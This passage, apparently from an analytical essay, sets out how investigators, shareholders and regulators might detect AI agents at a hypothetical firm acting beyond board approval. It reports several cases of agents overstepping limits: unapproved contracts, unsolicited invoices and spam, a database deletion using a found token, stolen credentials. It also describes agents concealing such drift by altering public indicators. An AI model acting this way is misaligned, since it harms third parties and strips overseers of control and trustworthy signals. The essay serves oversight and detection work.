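Perhaps the board ordered all of this and went further than it had announced, and the agents formed a separate company for each new contract to limit liability.

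Human managers might instead be committing fraud. For example, the finance chief might be signing inflated computing contracts with suppliers he secretly owns, moving the money through the subsidiaries, and using the real automation as a cover story.

Or Calder has drifted. Its agents are buying computing and signing contracts that the directors never approved, and no manager is stealing anything.

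All four changes fit all three explanations, so the investigator needs other facts to separate them:

| Question | Ordered by the board | Fraud by managers | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approved the contracts? | The directors, before anyone signed | A manager, perhaps with false papers | Nobody who can explain them |
| Does the computing exist? | Yes | Perhaps not, or it cost far too much | Yes |
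| What is it for? | Pension work | Pension work, on paper | Something outside the plan |
| Who gains? | Shareholders, if the plan works | Particular managers | Often no one at the company |
| What happens when the board orders a halt? | The buying stops | Managers stop or hide it | The buying may continue under another name |

Outsiders are most likely to be able to answer the second and fourth questions, because they can check whether a site draws power and sometimes who owns a supplier. The first question matters most, but the information needed to answer it is usually inside the company.

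A manager caught stealing could also blame the agents. Brinsa, a commentator, warns of this in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026). He reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. Brinsa cites PocketOS, a small software company where a coding agent deleted the main database in April. The agent had found the access token it needed in an unrelated file, so somebody had left the token where the agent could read it. If regulators follow Ferguson, they won't have to determine whether the cause was fraud or drift before they act against a company, but shareholders will still want to know whether to replace the managers or the software.

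### The arithmetic

Likelihood ratios, which compare how often a sign appears with and without drift, combine by multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3

Suppose 1% of companies as automated as Calder have drifted, which means odds of 1 to 99. The fall in headcount barely changes this, because nearly all such companies have cut staff. Suppose the other three signs have these ratios:

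- Computing commitments are three times what the directors announced: 3.
- The promise that a specialist reviews every disputed claim is gone: 2.
- Several subsidiaries hold contracts with no obvious link to pensions: 4.

The odds become 24 to 99, and the probability of drift is 24 ÷ (24 + 99), or about 20%.

Multiplying is valid only if companies with one sign are no more likely than others to have another, both among companies that have drifted and among those that haven't. Calder's first two signs probably fail this test. If the board let agents settle disputed claims, that one decision would both require more computing and make the old promise false. If the two signs together count as a factor of only 3, the odds are 12 to 99 and the probability is about 11%. The subsidiaries might follow from the same decision too. If all three signs together count as a factor of only 4, the probability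 is about 4%.

The prior matters just as much. If the signs are independent, a prior of 0.1% gives about a 2% probability of drift, while a prior of 5% gives 56%.

Even with a 20% chance of drift, fraud may be more likely. Dyck and colleagues estimated that about 10% of large US companies commit securities fraud in an average year. Suppose Calder started with that chance of fraud, and fraud is four times as likely as board-authorized automation to produce these three signs. The remaining 80% then splits into about 25% for fraud and 55% for authorized automation. It therefore makes sense to look early at who owns the suppliers.

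### No confirmed cases to learn from

These inputs are illustrative. No confirmed case of a drifted organization seems to be on record, so nobody can estimate the prior or the ratios from data.

The nearest documented episode is a very small experiment. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes how it gave seven AI models $300 each, a computer and 72 hours, and told them to make as much money as they could. An agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 hit the limits on its outgoing email and began sending invoices instead, because the payment company delivers those itself. It billed strangers $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered. Its recorded reasoning shows that it considered whether this was too aggressive and decided it was a legitimate sales action. Another agent, running on Grok 4.5, took 373 addresses from a forum thread for job seekers and emailed them so often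 that one recipient complained publicly.

Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents when it learned what they were doing, and voided the invoices. The conduct therefore did not last long enough to count as drift, and the instruction had ruled out almost nothing.

Andon Labs set stricter rules in a later test, including a ban on unsolicited outreach. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 businesses lost money and that the model with the smallest losses sold nothing. Fifteen businesses are too few to establish how common drift is, because even if none had drifted, the true rate could be as high as 18% at the 95% confidence level. Seventy-seven hours is also too short for a business to produce annual reports or long leases.

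Skyfall AI's three acquired businesses have been running for longer. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one business's monthly revenue has increased by 127.7%, while another's is still 3% below its level at purchase. Neither figure measures whether the system stayed within its instructions.

The break-in at Hugging Face was more serious because OpenAI's models used stolen credentials (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*). But nothing suggests that OpenAI as a whole had stopped obeying its principals.

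Longer trials could supply some of the missing numbers. Researchers could run a few hundred small businesses for a year, secretly give some of the agents a goal that conflicts with the owner's, and count the traces each group leaves. The results might not carry over to a company of Calder's size, but they would be better than guesses.

### Who notices first

Bottleneck Labs recorded every message and action of its agents, yet it stopped the invoices only after recipients of the agent's emails complained. This fits a distinction in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) between two ways of supervising government agencies. In police-patrol oversight, Congress looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning studies, visiting sites and holding hearings. In fire-alarm oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups access to information and the right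 to go to court, then responds when they complain.

Magazinnik explains in *The Bureaucracy*, a set of MIT lecture slides, that legislators prefer fire alarms because other people bear most of the cost. Legislators can also concentrate on problems their voters care about and take credit for fixing them.

An alarm goes off only if somebody feels the harm. Bawn, in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, notes that those who sound the alarm are by definition groups that an agency's decisions affect. A pensioner whom Calder's agents wrongly refuse will complain, and so may a losing bidder. But if the agents rent computing power for a purpose nobody approved, no outsider loses anything, so no one sounds the alarm. Catching this takes someone on patrol, such as an auditor, a bank examiner or an analyst comparing this year's filings with last year's.

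Complaints can also mislead, and *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) reviews models of how this happens. In one, an agency's clients complain when officials refuse them a benefit but never when officials wrongly grant one. At Calder, complaints would reveal underpayments but not overpayments. In another model, a watcher with extreme views complains so often that the person in charge stops listening. AI could make that worse, since anyone can now use it to generate a thousand plausible complaints in an afternoon.

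Cameron and Gordon conclude that a political challenger's alarm can be very informative, but only if voters can check it very easily. Otherwise the accused can dismiss it as fake. Someone who suspects Calder should therefore publish the lease and the permit number along with the accusation.

AI also makes patrols cheaper, since software can search filings and registers every night. That would help detect drift that has no victim, although an official would still have to decide which flagged companies to call.

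### When the organization knows the signs

AI models are trained on public text, which will probably include any published list of indicators. An organization that wants to hide its drift can then change the indicators that are easy to change.

Suppose 40% of drifted companies drop a promise of human review, compared with 20% of other companies, a ratio of 2. If half of the drifted companies that would have dropped the promise learn to leave the sentence in, only 20% of drifted companies drop it and the ratio falls to 1. Calder's lawyers could remove that sign by restoring one line, and the estimated chance that Calder has drifted would fall from 20% to 11% without any change in how Calder works.

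Organizations may also change their behavior to look good to observers. Cameron and Gordon describe research showing that when voters can see politicians' actions but not the results, politicians may take popular actions they expect to fail. Similarly, if outsiders judge a company by its number of human reviewers, it could hire 20 and give them only 20 seconds per case.

Third-party traces are more reliable because the organization would need outside help to change them. To avoid leaving a record of a large grid connection, Calder would have to use less power or spread its chips over many small sites. The second option costs more, which might attract the directors' attention, and involves more landlords, any of whom might talk.

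An investigator can make misconduct harder to hide by keeping secret which checks she will run. If she picks three of ten possible checks at random, an organization that wants to be sure of passing has to prepare for all ten. But a published check may deter some misconduct that a secret one wouldn't, so a regulator may want some of each.

Some drift isn't concealed. If an instruction got lost between a planning agent and a purchasing agent, neither has a reason to restore old wording or split up contracts to hide the change. Signs that are easy to hide would still work in such cases, which may well be more common at present than concealed drift.

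### What each observer can do

| Observer | Next step | Legal limit | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Send written questions about a filing | The company can give a narrow answer | Weeks to months |
| Regulator | Issue a subpoena or inspect | It must stay within the laws the regulator enforces | Often about two years until charges, if any |
| Investor | Ask questions on an earnings call or write to a director | No duty to answer | Days to a few months |
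| Investor | Vote against directors | Depends on other shareholders | Up to a year |
| Investor | Demand the company's books and records | Mostly formal board documents | Weeks if the company cooperates, a year or more if it fights |
| Journalist | Interview sources, request public records, publish | No power to compel; risk of a libel suit | Weeks to many months |

The SEC has to review each listed company's filings at least once every three years, and it eventually publishes its questions and the company's answers. Its staff need a formal order of investigation to issue subpoenas, and if a company refuses to comply, the SEC may have to go to court. The Labor Department can also demand records about the pension plans that Calder administers. Neither agency enforces obedience to a board, so an official needs to suspect a violation, such as a false statement to investors or mishandled pension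 money.

**Investors.** Shareholders can question managers on a quarterly call, if the company picks them to speak, and can vote directors out at the next annual meeting. They need to be careful with tips, because trading on confidential information from a former employee may be illegal.

Shareholders of Delaware companies can also demand to inspect books and records under Section 220 of the state's corporation law, though Delaware narrowed this right in March 2025. *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Holmes, Crough and colleagues, 2025) explains that shareholders now get formal documents by default, such as board meeting minutes and materials. Many of these categories go back three years. To get emails and other informal records, a shareholder has to show a "compelling need" and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those particular records are necessary. If a company lacks formal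 records, a court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the 2025 law in February 2026 (Montgomery, 2026, *Del. Supreme Court OKs Disputed Corporate Law Rework*).

This change hurts fraud investigators more than those looking for drift, because fraudsters reveal themselves in emails, while drift can show up as gaps in the minutes. If two years of Calder's minutes contain no vote on $120 million of computing, that is close to what the investigator needs to know. Holmes and colleagues, who advise companies, recommend keeping detailed minutes that match public disclosures, partly so that shareholders have less reason to ask for emails. This is good practice, but AI agents that draft the minutes could make them just as detailed and consistent about decisions the directors never discussed.

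A shareholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing needs only a "credible basis" for suspecting it, which Delaware's courts call the lowest burden of proof in the state's law. The procedural rules are stricter. According to McCarter & English's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Strict Enforcement of Section 220 Procedural Requirements*, a shareholder can lose the case by failing to verify the final version of the demand for records under oath, or by suing before the company has had five business days to respond. The company can also impose confidentiality, so a shareholder may be able to sue over a gap in the minutes but not publish it.

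Some companies don't reply at all. In the first decision under the amended law, Unation's largest shareholder won access by default because the company never appeared in court (A&O Shearman's *Court Of Chancery Issues First Decision Interpreting Amended Section 220*).

Reporters' articles can help shareholders force a company to hand over records. *The Delaware Supreme Court Issues a 3-2 Split Decision* (Rosenello and Brown) describes a case about Paramount Global, the media company. Press reports from 2023 and 2024, some with anonymous sources, led a shareholder to demand records. In March 2026, about two years after the latest of those reports, a majority of the judges held that a court may, in exceptional circumstances, consider articles published after the demand. All five agreed that courts may rely on articles with anonymous sources if the outlet is reputable.

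In June 2026 a magistrate in a related case went further and granted access to informal board materials because a New York Times article contradicted the minutes. Both cases fell under the old version of the law, and Rosenello and Brown caution that today's stricter test for informal records might change the result. Still, a former auditor may do more to open Calder's records by talking to a reporter than by writing to the company.

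### Ask, verify, compel, intervene

The response should become more forceful as the evidence improves. One way to set the threshold for a step is to compare what it would cost an innocent company with what it would save at a drifted one:

probability needed = cost if innocent ÷ (cost if innocent + saving if drifted)

Suppose a demand for records costs Calder $2 million in lawyers and staff time if it is innocent and saves $20 million if it has drifted. The demand is worthwhile if the probability of drift is above about 9%. If freezing all new contracts would cost an innocent Calder $30 million and save the same $20 million if it has drifted, the freeze is worthwhile only above 60%. Asking questions costs almost nothing, so an estimate of 11% and an estimate of 20% both justify asking questions and demanding records, but not a freeze.

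Starting from the cautious 11%, an investigation might go like this:

| Step | What the investigator learns | Ratio | Probability of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | Calder's reply doesn't say who approved the contracts | 1.5 | 15% |
| Verify | Two former auditors say that the contracts bypassed them | 4 | 42% |
| Compel | The board's minutes record no vote on the contracts | 5 | 78% |

She should ask individual directors a narrow question: who approved the six largest computing contracts, and on what date? She should send it on paper to their other offices, because Calder's agents may read and summarize mail sent to its own address. A vague reply would be weak evidence, since lawyers at innocent companies write those too. If a director replied "What contracts?", that would be much stronger evidence, with a ratio far above 1.5.

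She then looks for verification from people and records outside Calder's control. Besides talking to the auditors, she might check whether the leased sites draw power. If they do, a fraud with imaginary suppliers is less likely. She should speak to each auditor separately, because if one is only repeating what the other told him, they count as one witness.

**Compel.** By now a shareholder has a fair case for demanding the minutes, and a regulator may have grounds for a subpoena if Calder told investors that executives approve large contracts. The minutes could also clear the company. If they record a vote on a full list of the contracts, the ratio might be 0.05, and the probability would drop from 42% to about 4%. The investigator should then report that result as publicly as she raised the question. If the minutes record no vote, fraud is still possible, and the bank records should show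 whether any manager received money.

Only the board, a court or a regulator can **intervene**. Switching everything off would be dangerous, because 600 people can't do by hand what 4,000 used to do, and pensioners need their money every month. The board could start by taking away the agents' power to sign new contracts and telling the bank to refuse payments to new suppliers unless a director approves them. An outside firm could then review the existing contracts. If new commitments keep appearing after the freeze and no manager is behind them, that would be much stronger evidence of drift than anything in the table.

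Under the EU's AI Act, regulators can require a provider to correct an AI system, restrict access to it or withdraw it, and they can impose fines. They can sometimes also ask third parties to cut off the interface through which customers reach the system, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). But these powers apply to breaches of the Act, and an agent that ignores its board may not have committed one. Cutting off a model would also affect every other company that uses it.

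Punishing individuals may not work either. *machine organizations*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that if an officer no longer does the job their title describes, sending them to prison won't change how the organization functions. The threat of prison could still help beforehand, since an executive who might be jailed for what the agents sign has a good reason to read it. A fine would fall on Calder's shareholders, who are among the people the agents had stopped obeying.
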